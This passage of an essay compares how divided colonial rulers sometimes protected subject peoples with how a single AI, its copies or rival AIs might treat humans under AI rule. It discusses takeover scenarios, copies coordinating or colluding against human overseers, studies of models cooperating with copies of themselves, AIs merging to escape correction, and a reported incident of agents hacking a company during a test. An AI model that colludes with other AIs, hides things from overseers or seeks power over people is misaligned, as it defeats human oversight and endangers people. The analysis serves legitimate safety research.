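London's rule did not in itself protect people. Settlers took most of Victoria and killed many of its people while Britain still governed the district. The transfer of power to settlers mattered because colonized peoples had occasionally succeeded by appealing to London. Khoikhoi petitioners could defeat the vagrancy law of 1834 because it needed London's approval. Once settlers controlled the government, Britain usually would not intervene when a people appealed to it against them.

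### The mita and the haciendas

Historians choose which cases to write about, so a list of their cases cannot show how common protection was. Some economists and political scientists have instead looked for the effects of colonial institutions across whole regions. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) studies the mita, which sent men to the silver mines at Potosí and the mercury mines at Huancavelica. The men came from more than 200 communities, all inside a fixed boundary.

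Dell compared districts just inside the boundary with districts just outside it, along a stretch in southern Peru where the altitude and the people are similar on both sides. Spanish tax assessments made just before the draft suggest that officials thought the two sides were about equally prosperous. In 2001, nearly two centuries after the mita ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 percent less than those outside. Children inside were also about 6 percentage points more likely to be stunted (very short for their age, a sign of poor nutrition).

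Dell's explanation reverses the roles of the Crown and the colonists in most accounts of Spanish America. Outside the boundary, colonists built up haciendas, estates with their own resident workers. Landowners did not want to lose workers to the mines for a year, so the Crown restricted haciendas inside the boundary and kept the land in the hands of Indian communities, whose harvests also helped feed the underpaid conscripts. In 1689 the mita districts had one hacienda each on average, about eleven fewer than Dell estimates they would have had without the draft.

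After independence, Peru abolished communal landholding without giving peasants enforceable titles, and landowners seized much of the land. Districts with older haciendas were more stable, and their landowners had the connections to get roads built. Dell concludes that large landowners had shielded people from a state that took even more, though they did not mean to make anyone else prosperous.

The Crown's policy near Potosí complicates the case that it was a protector. It defended Indian land there for some of the same reasons it gave in Mexico, including a fear that the population would collapse, but near Potosí the land also subsidized the mines. The government was harsher than the landowners, and nobody above it could restrain it. The division that helped people was between the Crown and the landowners who wanted to keep their workers.

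The consumption estimate comes from fewer than 1,500 households, and in Dell's most flexible model it is too imprecise to rule out a difference of zero. The claim about landowners is a hypothesis that fits the historical record. Living standards in 2001 also reflect everything that happened after the draft.

Some of Dell's evidence dates from the colonial period. In a church census of 1689, the ratio of men to women was 22 percent lower in mita districts than in exempt ones. In the exempt districts she could check, more than half the people came from families that the colonial state had assigned elsewhere, compared with about a third in mita districts. This suggests that many people escaped the draft by moving, even though they had to give up their land and either pay extra taxes or attach themselves to a hacienda.

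### Schooling near the Guaraní missions

Valencia Caicedo (2017), in *The Mission*, looked for lasting effects of the Jesuit missions among the Guaraní. He compared 578 municipalities in Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay by their distance from the nearest mission, controlling for climate and terrain. In the Brazilian municipalities, people living 100 kilometres closer to a mission had about two-thirds of a year more schooling, where the average was five years. Incomes near the missions were also about 10 percent higher. In the published version, Valencia Caicedo (2019) puts the education advantage at 10 to 15 percent, 250 years after the Jesuits left.

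To check whether the Jesuits had just chosen better places, Valencia Caicedo looked at missions they founded but abandoned before 1659, including those in the Guairá, and found no such advantage there. This is useful evidence, but the Jesuits abandoned these missions mainly because of slave raids, so the ones that lasted may also have been in safer places. The result held when he controlled for distance to the old border with Portuguese territory.

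He also found no lasting benefit near Franciscan missions to the Guaraní, and attributes the difference to the Jesuits' emphasis on reading, writing and crafts. His own sources suggest another possible explanation. The Franciscans were more willing to work with the encomienda, while the Jesuits got the Crown to lower the labour and taxes their Guaraní owed. Both orders' missions began with around 1,500 people each. By 1730 the Jesuit missions were nearly three times that size, while the Franciscan ones had hardly grown.

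Protection from the encomenderos could explain part of that gap, although newcomers, food supplies and epidemics also affected the numbers. If it does, protection as well as teaching might have contributed to the modern advantage in schooling. Valencia Caicedo's comparison cannot separate the two, because the Jesuits provided both in the same towns.

### Missionaries and democracy

Woodberry makes the broadest claim for missionaries in *The Missionary Roots of Liberal Democracy* (2012). He argues that Protestants who wanted converts made stable democracy more likely by spreading schools, printing and voluntary organizations and by pushing for colonial reforms. In his statistical analysis, the historical presence of Protestant missionaries accounts for about half the variation in democracy across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. A 2009 version of the paper covered 141 countries outside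 Europe.

Nikolova and Polansky (2020), in *Conversionary Protestants Do Not Cause Democracy*, repeated the analysis with 26 other measures of democracy, averaged over a longer period, and found that the relationship was no longer significant. Other political scientists have reproduced the overall link but found little sign that it worked through printing or voluntary organizations, so the explanation is more doubtful than the correlation.

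Another problem is that missionaries may not have settled at random. Woodberry treats their spread as a natural experiment, arguing that the class structures and landholding patterns that might explain democracy in Europe did not decide where missionaries settled abroad. In a 2018 working paper on the economics of missionary expansion, Jedwab, Meier zu Selhausen and Moradi traced missions in Ghana from 1751 to 1932 and collected data on others across Africa. They found that missionaries started in healthier, richer places that were easier to reach, and moved to poorer ones later. A region could therefore owe its later success to the advantages that had attracted missionaries.

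Even if Woodberry is right, a country's level of democracy in the late twentieth century is weak evidence about whether a missionary stopped a governor from burning villages in 1890. Most of this research has the same limitation. Dell's main results and Valencia Caicedo's concern people alive now, and a colonial subject could have suffered badly in a place that later did well. Galán's comparison of the two royal courts in Mexico is more direct evidence because it measures who won land cases at the time. But it shows the effect of a strong court, not a missionary, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of the Cape or Bechuanaland.

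### The conditions in each case

The best evidence for the five conditions is therefore still the comparison of cases. In the table below, the protector is the group most likely to help the subjects, whether or not it did. The entries are judgements made knowing how each case ended, which makes it easy to find something missing from a failure. Still, some of the pattern does not depend on close calls. News reached a possible protector in nearly every failure, so a lack of news was rarely the problem. Direct access mattered less than it might seem, because the Congolese had very little of it and the Cherokee had a great deal.

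Control of the government comes closest to distinguishing the cases where division protected people from those where it did not. Where the harsher group held or gained control, protection usually ended. The Congo Free State is the main exception. Leopold was the government there, but he was also king of a small country, and his rule over the Congo depended on recognition by stronger ones.

| Case | Protector gained from subjects' survival or autonomy | Harsher group could not remove its power | News reached it | Subjects could reach it and had something to offer | Harsher group did not control the government | Result |
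|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Laws, from 1542 (Crown) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Slavery banned, encomienda weakened |
| Potosí mita, 1573–1812 (landowners) | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Forced labour for over two centuries |
| Guaraní missions, to 1750 (Jesuits and Crown) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most families kept out of the encomienda |
| American frontier, 1763–83 (Crown) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only until independence | Some delay, then loss of the land |
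| Cape Colony, 1828–47 (missionaries and Parliament) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Freer labour, land returned for eleven years |
| Cherokee, 1830–38 (missionaries and Supreme Court) | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Removal |
| Matabeleland, 1888–93 (missionaries) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Conquest |
| Bechuanaland, 1895 (missionaries and voters) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Three reserves kept |
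| Western Australia, 1890–97 (governor's board) | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | Board abolished |
| Congo Free State, 1890s–1908 (missionaries, merchants and Britain) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | End of the worst rubber terror |
| French Congo, 1900s (French reformers) | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Report kept secret, concessions continued |
| South Africa, 1909 (British Parliament) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | White-only parliament, then the land act |

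## The case that one AI and its copies would not divide

Colonial rulers were divided partly because they had to rule through people with interests and opinions of their own. Charles V needed encomenderos to hold Peru for him, and the encomenderos wanted estates to leave to their sons. Antonio de Mendoza, his viceroy in New Spain, held back orders he thought would start a rebellion. Colonial subjects could sometimes make use of the quarrels that followed.

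An AI that ruled over humans could fill all these posts with copies of itself. The copies would have the same weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. They could pass information to each other in seconds, whereas a letter from Lima took months to reach Spain. They would not need to compete for pay or rank, and they would have no children to provide for. The case that an AI would not divide as colonizers did is based on these differences.

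### Government by copies

There could be a great many copies, because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, assumes for illustration that training the first AI with human-level skills takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. With the computing power used for training, the developer could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would equal between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

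Karnofsky thinks a population of this size could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than humans. He also doubts that spreading AI among many companies and governments would create a protective balance of power, because it would not matter who had originally owned the AIs if they had goals different from ours and were willing to work together. But he assumes that they would work together, and considers only what they could then do.

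*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives reasons to expect that an AI and its copies would not divide. The paper is about emulations, software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An operator could save an emulation while it was loyal and alert, test it in staged situations, and make any number of copies. Each copy would work briefly before the operator deleted it and started a fresh one from the same saved state, so its values would have no time to drift. Shulman imagines a government staffing its army, bureaucracy and police with such copies, perhaps with one to watch each resident. The government could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent.

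The scheme needs copies that accept deletion. Shulman thinks some would, because they cared more about a shared cause than about their own survival, or because they regarded another copy's survival as their own. He also argues that even a fairly selfish emulation might want its copies to be loyal to each other. Suppose A is about to become B and C, and cares equally about both. If B and C each cared only about themselves, they might fight, and A would dislike the result whichever won. A would do better to make them care about each other first. Groups of loyal copies would also work more cheaply than self-interested individuals, so they would tend to take over in a competitive market.

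In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from emulations to intelligent programs in general. Language models already work partly as he described. Each new conversation starts from the same weights, and what an instance learns during a task disappears unless somebody saves it.

If colonial officials had been reset every few days, as in Shulman's scheme, some of the people who did most for colonial subjects could not have helped them as they did. Las Casas held an encomienda for years before he turned against the system, and resets would have kept returning him to his earlier contentment with it. William Thomas could help the people of Port Phillip get land in 1859 because he had by then worked among them for two decades.

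A government of copies would be a singleton if nobody could challenge it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A singleton can still be divided internally, since a democratic world republic would qualify and its people could disagree about nearly everything.

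Bostrom worries that there would be nothing outside a singleton to correct it. When an ordinary state goes bad, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and reformers can copy better-run countries. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Much of what limited King Leopold's rule in the Congo came from outside, as Congolese people escaped over the French border and the British government put pressure on him. A singleton made of copies would have no outside rivals and, if Shulman is right, little internal disagreement.

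### Five hundred officials

Suppose 500 officials know that their government is secretly starving a province, and each has a 1 percent chance of telling the outside world. If they decide independently, the chance that they all keep quiet is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent, so the chance that at least one speaks out is about 99.3 percent.

If the officials are instead so alike that they all make the same decision, there is a 1 percent chance that all of them speak out and a 99 percent chance that none do. On average five officials speak out in both versions, but when they decide independently, a handful nearly always do.

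Partial similarity also has a large effect. If the officials formed ten groups of 50, and everyone in a group made the same decision, the chance of hearing from any of them would be a little under 10 percent. With 69 independent groups, the chance would be about 50 percent.

Whether copies of a model are like the identical officials depends on what the 1 percent refers to. If it is our estimate of the chance that training produced a model that would speak out about starvation, then running 500 instances makes speaking out no more likely than running one. But the 1 percent could also be how often the same model speaks out, since language models choose their words partly at random and different instances see different things. In that case, 500 separate runs are like 500 independent officials, even though they share every weight.

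An AI that wanted silence could test for dissent in advance by running its copies through staged situations, as Shulman suggests, and discarding any version that ever spoke out. To keep the chance of anyone speaking out in 500 independent runs to 1 percent, it would need a version that spoke out less than about once in 50,000 runs. With Karnofsky's 300 million copies, the rate would have to be about once in 30 billion. A very large government of copies might therefore produce an occasional dissenter however carefully the AI selected them.

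It is less clear that a dissenter would help anyone. Roger Casement could send his report on the Congo to the British government, which Leopold did not control. Under AI custody, a dissenting copy might have nobody to report to except the people it was trying to help, and the other copies could delete it. A single copy protesting without any power would not make the AI a divided ruler.

Similarity between copies could also help humans. If one copy cares about humans, the rest probably do too, and there may be no harsh group to protect people from. Colonized peoples usually faced colonizers with different aims, such as working them to death or baptizing them. People governed by copies would be more likely to face a single attitude, good or bad. A lack of division is therefore not bad in itself, but it makes the original AI's character matter more, because people mistreated by one copy would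 have little chance of finding a kinder one.

### Likeness between separately built AIs

Mostly for economic reasons, some researchers expect the same of advanced AIs in general, even when different organizations build them. Once a company has paid to train an enormous model, it can run many copies cheaply, and most other organizations will rent those copies instead of training their own model. A government that does not want to depend on a foreign company may still train one, but failure would be very expensive, so it will probably stick closely to a method that has already worked. Developers will also use their first advanced AIs to help build the next ones, which may inherit the goals of the first. By the time training becomes cheap enough for people who want to try something different, their systems may be too far behind to matter.

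If this is right, we should not count on good AIs to restrain bad ones, because the AIs would mostly be good or bad together. Similar training might even produce the same mistaken goal in each of them. As a rough historical parallel, opposing air forces in the Second World War flew fighter planes of much the same design.

The argument is weakest in its step from similar designs to similar goals. Companies adapt a general model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A model that one company has fine-tuned to trade shares and another has fine-tuned to comfort patients might end up with different aims. The usual reply is that fine-tuning only directs an already capable system to a particular task and leaves its deeper goals alone. It is hard to know which view is right without a better understanding of how training gives a model its goals. The economic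 argument is also much stronger for copies of a single model, because they have the same design.

### When copies might betray each other

Exact copies can still have reasons to act against each other. Suppose two instances of a model are hiding something from humans who still have some power. Each can stay silent or report the other for a reward. If both stay silent, each gets a payoff of 3. If both report, each gets 1. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each instance does better by reporting, regardless of the other's choice, but both do worse if both report than if both stay silent.

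What an instance should do depends on how it thinks about the other's choice. It might treat its own choice as evidence that a copy of itself will probably do the same. Let p be the chance that the two choices match. If the instance keeps ranks, it gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3p. If it breaks ranks, it gets 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4p. Keeping ranks is better when 3p > 5 − 4p, which means p must be greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent. Two instances that reasoned this way and were nearly certain to match would keep ranks.

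An instance might instead count only what its choice causes, and its choice cannot change what the other instance does. If the other keeps ranks, this instance gets 5 by breaking ranks instead of 3 by keeping them. If the other breaks ranks, this instance gets 1 by breaking ranks too, instead of 0. It therefore breaks ranks every time, even against a perfect copy, and since the copy reasons in the same way, both get 1. Philosophers call this way of reasoning causal decision theory and the previous one evidential decision theory, and they still disagree about which is correct.

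In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar the other player was to it, from 0 to 100 percent. When they weren't told about similarity, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, betrayed the other player nearly every time. When they were told, six of the nine went from always betraying at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, with most of the change coming before 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed the other player at every level, and often reasoned that it had no control over the other's decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent and never cooperated at higher levels.

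The written reasoning of these models suggests that they cooperated mostly because they expected to benefit, and they seldom mentioned the good of both players. Some models were easily persuaded and cooperated more even when the similarity figure was random noise. Kundu and colleagues ran only ten trials for each setting, and the nine models did not include the most capable ones available. But the researchers cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential reasoning. If that trend continues, advanced copies with separate interests may cooperate more readily than today's models do.

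Copies would also find some kinds of cooperation easier than others. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had instances of the same model play single-round games without communicating, and told each instance that the others were running the same model. The two strongest models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, usually did better than players choosing independently would. The smaller models often did well when both players had to choose the same thing, but several did almost as badly as possible when the players had to choose different things, because two copies with the same information tend to make the same choice. Most of the smaller models also did badly in teams of two or three. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the two strongest models in teams because of the cost.

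This would matter most for AIs trying to plot under human supervision with no safe way to talk. Once AIs held power, one copy could openly tell another which task to take.

The dilemma disappears if the copies share a goal. Suppose each of two instances cares only about their combined payoff. That payoff is 6 if both keep ranks, 5 if one betrays the other, and 2 if both betray. Keeping ranks gives a higher total whatever the other instance does, so it makes no difference whether an instance reasons evidentially or causally. A reward for betrayal could tempt an instance only if it wanted the reward for itself. Humans might also have very little to offer an instance in custody.

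### Instances that want their own success

The strongest objection is that instances of a model may not share a goal in this sense, even if training gave them identical goals. Two instances that each aim to make "my task" succeed have the same goal in words, but their goals conflict when only one task can have the computers. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what they refer to depends on who has them. The encomenderos wanted much the same thing, Indians to work for them, and they fought each other over it in Peru in the 1540s.

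Current AI agents give this objection some support. Developers mostly train a model to do well at the task in front of it, and different instances receive different instructions and build up different records of what they have done. When several agents work together, one usually gives orders to the others. They rarely work as equals, and hardly any system treats them as parts of one mind. In 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents hacked another company during an internal test, one of them treated a peer as an ally rather than as part of itself, reasoning that helping the peer would do nothing for its own task but might benefit the group.

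On this view, a society of AI agents would be much like a society of very clever humans. There will be many agents because hardware limits make it easier to run thousands of instances than to build one gigantic mind. They will bargain and sometimes cheat if they have interests of their own. Otherwise they will serve whoever writes their instructions, and those people will have conflicting interests. A developer could try to give every instance a shared identity, but that might lose some useful variety and let an outsider trick the AI by pretending to be one of its instances.

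What a model means by "I" may be fairly easy to change. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that train a model to identify with its weights, a single instance, its whole family of models, a goal or a preference, to find out whether this changes its behaviour. Philosophers have not settled which of these a model should identify with. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses Beckmann and Butlin's comparison of two ways to count AI minds. One is to look for a mind within each instance, and the other is to group together stretches of different instances of a model that show the same persona. They consider the evidence preliminary.

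If identity is this flexible, we may not be able to infer much from how companies train agents today about an AI that trained its own successors. Such an AI would be in the position of Shulman's A and would have good reason to make its copies care about the same things. The argument from current agents is therefore strongest for the next few years and weakens as AIs gain control over how they are made.

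The economist Robin Hanson doubts that even a determined AI could keep its copies united at reasonable cost. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replies that copies have to adapt to different kinds of work, and that there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version that is fairly good at everything could be much worse at each job than a specialist. The copies' values may also drift apart as they specialize, and finding and correcting this could be expensive. Hanson points out that loyalty in nature and in human organizations is usually strongest in small groups, and that people with the same values can still coordinate badly. He argues that copies could get most of the benefits of cooperation from contracts and property rights, as humans do.

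He concedes that copies with the same intensive training would find it somewhat easier to agree. His reply mainly disputes the idea that one group of copies would come to run the whole world, and it does not rule out large groups that are united on most things. Since he and Shulman were writing about emulated humans, neither said much about minds that might never have cared about their own survival.

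Even if Hanson is right that instances come to want different things, people would benefit only if some of those instances had a reason to want people alive and well, and the power to act on it. An instance that ran hospitals might have such a reason. If it judged itself by how many patients recovered, it would object when the instance in charge of power stations cut off the hospitals' electricity, and their interests would conflict. But somebody would have to settle the conflict. If that was another instance, which could reset the hospital manager or give it a new task, the manager would be in much the same position as the protectors at Port Phillip, whose budget was controlled by officials who disagreed with them.

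Most disputes between instances would probably not involve human welfare. Two instances could compete for the same computers for years without either having a use for people, and whichever one won would treat people the same way.

### One ruler with mixed goals

An undivided AI could still treat people well if it cared about them slightly. This is different from a division, though the two are easy to confuse. In a division, a group with some power of its own takes people's side. An undivided AI would have people's welfare as one of several goals, and would itself decide how much of the others to give up for it.

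Suppose an AI rates every possible future with two scores between 0 and 1. One measures the AI's industry as a fraction of the most it could build, and the other measures how well humans are doing. It weights the industry score at 0.999 and the human score at 0.001. Raising human welfare from the bottom of the scale to the top is then worth 0.001 to the AI, so it will do this if it takes less than about a tenth of a percent of its industry. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of an AI's resources, this AI would keep them alive, though it would let them die if that took 1 percent.

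In some ways people would be safer with this AI than with a divided government. The Guaraní lost their protection when Spain wanted a port that Portugal held, and the Khoikhoi lost much of theirs when Britain gave power to the colonists. If a stable agent's goals included even a small concern for people's welfare, that concern would not depend on an election or an alliance. The agent would also have a reason to find out how people were doing, as the viceroy in Mexico City did when he read complaints from colonial subjects.

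But people could do very little to improve their position. The three chiefs from Bechuanaland bypassed Joseph Chamberlain and appealed to the chapels, whose members could make trouble for him. People who thought the AI's weight of 0.001 was too low could complain only to the AI, which would already have counted their welfare at that weight. They would also have no one else to appeal to about what the AI counted as welfare, which would matter a great deal too.

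The Spanish Crown had mixed goals of this kind. It protected village land in Mexico when it gave up little by doing so, but it kept drafting men for the mines at Potosí because the silver paid for its armies. Some families escaped the draft by attaching themselves to a hacienda, but under a single agent there would be no other employer to turn to.

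## Whether rival AIs would side with humans or settle with each other

People living under several rival AIs could ask one of them for help against another. Native nations in North America did this for generations, getting gifts, guns and trade from European empires that wanted them as allies. But rivals can also make a deal with each other, and then they no longer need allies. Writers on AI disagree about which to expect.

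*The polarity problem* argues that an outcome with several AI powers would probably be safer for humanity than one with a single AI power. Whether there would be any rivals depends partly on timing. If the first AI to seek power gains it quickly relative to the delay before a second appears, the second may be too weak to defend itself. Even if the second arrives in time, people benefit only if one of the two has some reason to help them.

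### What an offer of help is worth

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. In the model, two parties want the same resources and can either fight for all of them or divide them. Because fighting destroys resources, both would do better with some division than with a war. They fight only if they disagree about who would win, or if they cannot trust each other to keep to the terms.

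Suppose two rivals, A and B, both claim a territory worth 100. Each would lose 20 by going to war, whoever won, and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting. Together they expect 60, so peace would save them 40. If they share that saving equally, each gets 30 + 20 = 50, or half the territory.

The territory's inhabitants are too weak to fight either rival, but they know the terrain. With their help, A would have a 70 percent chance of winning. A would then expect 70 − 20 = 50 from a war, and B would expect 30 − 20 = 10. Peace would still save 40, and splitting that saving equally now gives A 70 and B 30. A has gained 20 from the offer of help, even though there was no war and the help was never used.

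The inhabitants get part of that 20 only if they can withhold their help. In the First World War, Britain used about a million African porters in its campaign against German East Africa, and roughly one in ten died. Britain conscripted many of them, so it didn't need to offer them a share of what it won.

If the inhabitants can refuse, and can also threaten to help B, they can ask for more than 20. A would end up with 70 if they helped A and only 30 if they helped B, so A would give up to 40 to have them on its side. B would give as much for the same reason. But if A gave them 40, A and B would each have 30. The rivals would do better to agree that neither will deal with the inhabitants and return to 50 each.

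European governments made a somewhat similar agreement in Brussels in 1890, banning the sale of most modern firearms across a wide belt of Africa. They presented the ban as a measure against the slave trade, but it also made it harder for African rulers to buy guns from one empire and use them against another.

The weak also get less for their help if they compete with each other. If two villages know the ground equally well, each has a reason to ask for less than the other. Humans are divided into states and companies that might each have close ties to a different AI, so some people expect future conflicts to have AIs and humans on both sides. Humans would then find it difficult to hold out together for good terms.

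The Iroquois, a league of nations in what is now New York, benefited from this kind of bargaining for about sixty years. In 1701 they made peace with France while keeping their alliance with England, and they stayed out of most of the fighting between the two. Both empires sent them gifts and competed for their trade, because each feared they would join the other. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the Iroquois had as many warriors as before but only one empire to bargain with. The British commander, Jeffrey Amherst, then cut back gifts and gunpowder for Native nations, which helped cause the war of 1763.

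### Why AIs might settle with each other

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, imagines humanity sharing the world with 20 superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any person), all with different goals. He thinks they would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". One reason he gives is that humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, whereas he expects the AIs to be able to reason about each other's. An AI could then check whether another would keep a promise. He concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably act as a single agent, even if people had set them against each other. In the model's terms, A and B would trust each other enough to divide the territory without a war.

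AIs might also combine. In *trade or merge?*, computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares them with two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities when one knows something the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but find it harder to make everyone in the larger company work for its owners. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies. Two AIs could build a third to pursue a compromise between their goals and give it all their resources, which would leave neither able to break the agreement later.

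Dai returned to the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, where he notes that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, the AIs that people can control would be at a disadvantage, which is a problem for people who want to build safe AIs.

Today's AIs cannot merge, and it is unclear whether later ones could. A neural network has no separate list of its goals that another AI could read, and an AI could show a rival only the code it wanted the rival to see. Software that can copy itself to other computers is hard to punish for breaking an agreement. Even two AIs that trusted each other completely would have to decide how much weight to give each one's goals in the compromise. Supporters of the idea reply that some AIs will have goals that are easier to separate and inspect,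 and that these AIs will do better than the rest because they can merge. But the ability to cooperate may improve gradually, leaving a period when rival AIs still distrust each other.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* reaches the same conclusion as Yudkowsky without relying on merging or readable code. It argues that powerful groups exploit weaker ones together, even when they hate each other, because they can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weaker groups.

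In the post's story, two industrial nations that are enemies want a tribe's land. A member of the tribe offers to help one nation cheat the other in return for protection. The tribe asks for little, and the nation considers the offer seriously. But before it next meets the tribe, it meets its enemy many times. The two nations also discuss trade and treaties, where a concession could be worth more than anything the tribe has. The nation hints at the tribe's offer to win a point in these talks, and its enemy works out what is going on and makes a better offer than the tribe's.

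This is close to what happened when A used the inhabitants' offer to get 20 more from B and did not have to pay the inhabitants. The story also explains why the inhabitants might not be able to prevent it. They would have to know what A and B were saying to each other and change their offer as quickly as A and B changed theirs.

### The partition of Africa

People who expect AIs to settle with each other often cite the European powers, which fought each other for centuries but still divided much of the world between them. A reader who replied to the *Common-Sense Case* disputed this history, arguing that the colonizers were racing each other and cooperated very little, and that pre-industrial peoples took one side or the other. The reader also thought their choice of side had mattered, citing the Cherokee, who fared better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. The post's author asked how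 often the colonized had ended up better off by playing the colonizers against each other.

The reader's description fits North America before 1763, when Britain and France fought several wars there. It fits late nineteenth-century Africa much less well. In November 1884 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, opened a conference in Berlin on European claims in Africa. Fourteen states sent delegates, but no African government did. The sultan of Zanzibar asked to take part, and the powers turned him down.

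The treaty the delegates signed in February 1885 included the free-trade rules that Liverpool merchants later invoked, provided for free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers, and set rules for new claims on the African coast. A state had to notify the others of its claim and have enough authority in the area to protect existing rights there. Africa's colonial borders came from treaties between pairs of governments, most of them signed in the following years, and not from the delegates drawing lines across a map, as popular accounts often have it. Governments also recognized Leopold II as ruler of the Congo through separate agreements.

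The conference alone is therefore a weaker example of a settlement than its reputation suggests, but the treaties together are a good one. By 1914 European states ruled about nine-tenths of Africa. Britain and France came close to war in 1898, when their expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, but they agreed on a border the next year. Governments also traded African claims for things they wanted elsewhere, much as the nations in the story do. In 1890 Germany accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar as part of a deal that gave Germany the North Sea island of Heligoland.

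At Berlin the American delegate, John Kasson, proposed that the powers recognize a new claim only if the inhabitants had freely consented to it. The other delegates did not pursue his proposal, and they provided no way to enforce the treaty's promise about African welfare. That promise was useless to the Congolese until the campaign against Leopold invoked it nearly two decades later. A settlement between rulers can therefore include a promise that helps people who had no part in making it, though they may wait a long time to benefit.

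Some people also gained from European rivalry in these years. Menelik II of Ethiopia got rifles from both France and Italy, and in 1896 he defeated an Italian army at Adwa and kept his country independent. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies, so they agreed in 1896 that neither would send troops into Siam's central valley without the other's consent. Siam had no part in the agreement. Siam later had to give up more outlying territory to both, but it never became a colony.

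Unlike in the bargaining example, Britain and France settled with each other and Siam still benefited. Each preferred an independent Siam to a shared border. Rival AIs could similarly leave people alone if each feared what the other would do with the land or power stations that people held. But the AIs could instead separate themselves with an empty strip of land or a machine they both trusted.

### AIs that care a little about people

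The reader who disputed the colonial history also argued that rival AIs would not all be equally indifferent to humans. An AI that cares only about its own odd goal has little in common with other such AIs. AIs that developers have partly aligned with human-friendly goals have different faults, but they all care about people to some extent. They could most easily form an alliance around that shared concern. The remaining AIs might then join forces against that alliance, as Germany and Japan did against the Allies in the Second World War despite having little in common.

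Suppose ten AIs each give 80 percent of the weight in their goals to a private project that no other AI cares about, and 20 percent to human welfare. If they merged in the way Dai describes, with an equal say for each, every project would get 8 percent of the weight in the combined goals. Human welfare would still get 20 percent, two and a half times as much as any project. Merging would then help people by diluting the goals that the AIs did not share.

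If only one of the ten AIs cared about people, human welfare would get 2 percent of the combined weight, which could still be enough to keep people alive. Even if that AI gave human welfare a weight of only 0.001, the merged AI would give it 0.0001, far above Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of the share of resources needed. An AI with a slight concern for people could also ask for their survival as part of an ordinary deal, and the others would have little reason to refuse because it would take so few resources.

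Much therefore depends on whether any party to a settlement cares about people at all. The *Common-Sense Case* assumes that none does, which the reader considered quite unlikely. But if one AI did care about people, a rival that did not could use them as hostages, threatening to harm them unless the first AI gave up some of its territory.

The comparison with the Second World War is less encouraging when it includes colonial subjects. The Allies declared in 1941 that all peoples should be able to choose their own government. Winston Churchill soon told Parliament that the declaration was mainly about the countries under Nazi rule, and that Britain's colonies were a separate matter. An alliance of AIs that cared about people might likewise leave many of them out, or care for them in a way that few would have chosen for themselves.

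### A shared law

Robin Hanson thinks that whether AIs obey the law matters more than what they value. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country for retirement. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she needs the locals to respect her savings, whether or not they share her values. Hanson argues that if robots keep the peace with humans through the same law they use among themselves, people could live well on the income from their assets.

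*Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that powerful robots might go on respecting the property of people who could not defend it, out of concern for the robots' own property. When everyone in a large group has promised to defend whoever is under attack, a few members who plan to rob somebody risk punishment by the rest, unless they can persuade a majority to join them before anyone reports the plan. And once a majority had robbed one minority, its members would have more reason to fear that some of them would be next.

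For example, suppose ten equally powerful AIs each own 9.9 percent of everything and humans own the other 1 percent. If the AIs took the humans' share at no cost, each would gain 0.1 percent of the total. But if the theft made each AI 1 percentage point more likely to lose everything in a later theft, its expected loss would be 0.099 percent of the total, almost as much as it gained. If the risk rose by any more than that, the AIs would do better to leave humans alone.

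The argument works only if robbing humans makes a later robbery of AIs more likely. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges that this might not happen if there were an obvious line between humans and AIs, because each AI could expect the others to stop there and so feel safe joining in. The post therefore recommends against separate laws for humans and AIs. It also suggests that people would be safer with a wide variety of AIs and human–machine mixtures, and with many friendships and business dealings between them, because these would blur the line. Having many powerful AIs would also help, since three could agree on a robbery more easily than a million could.

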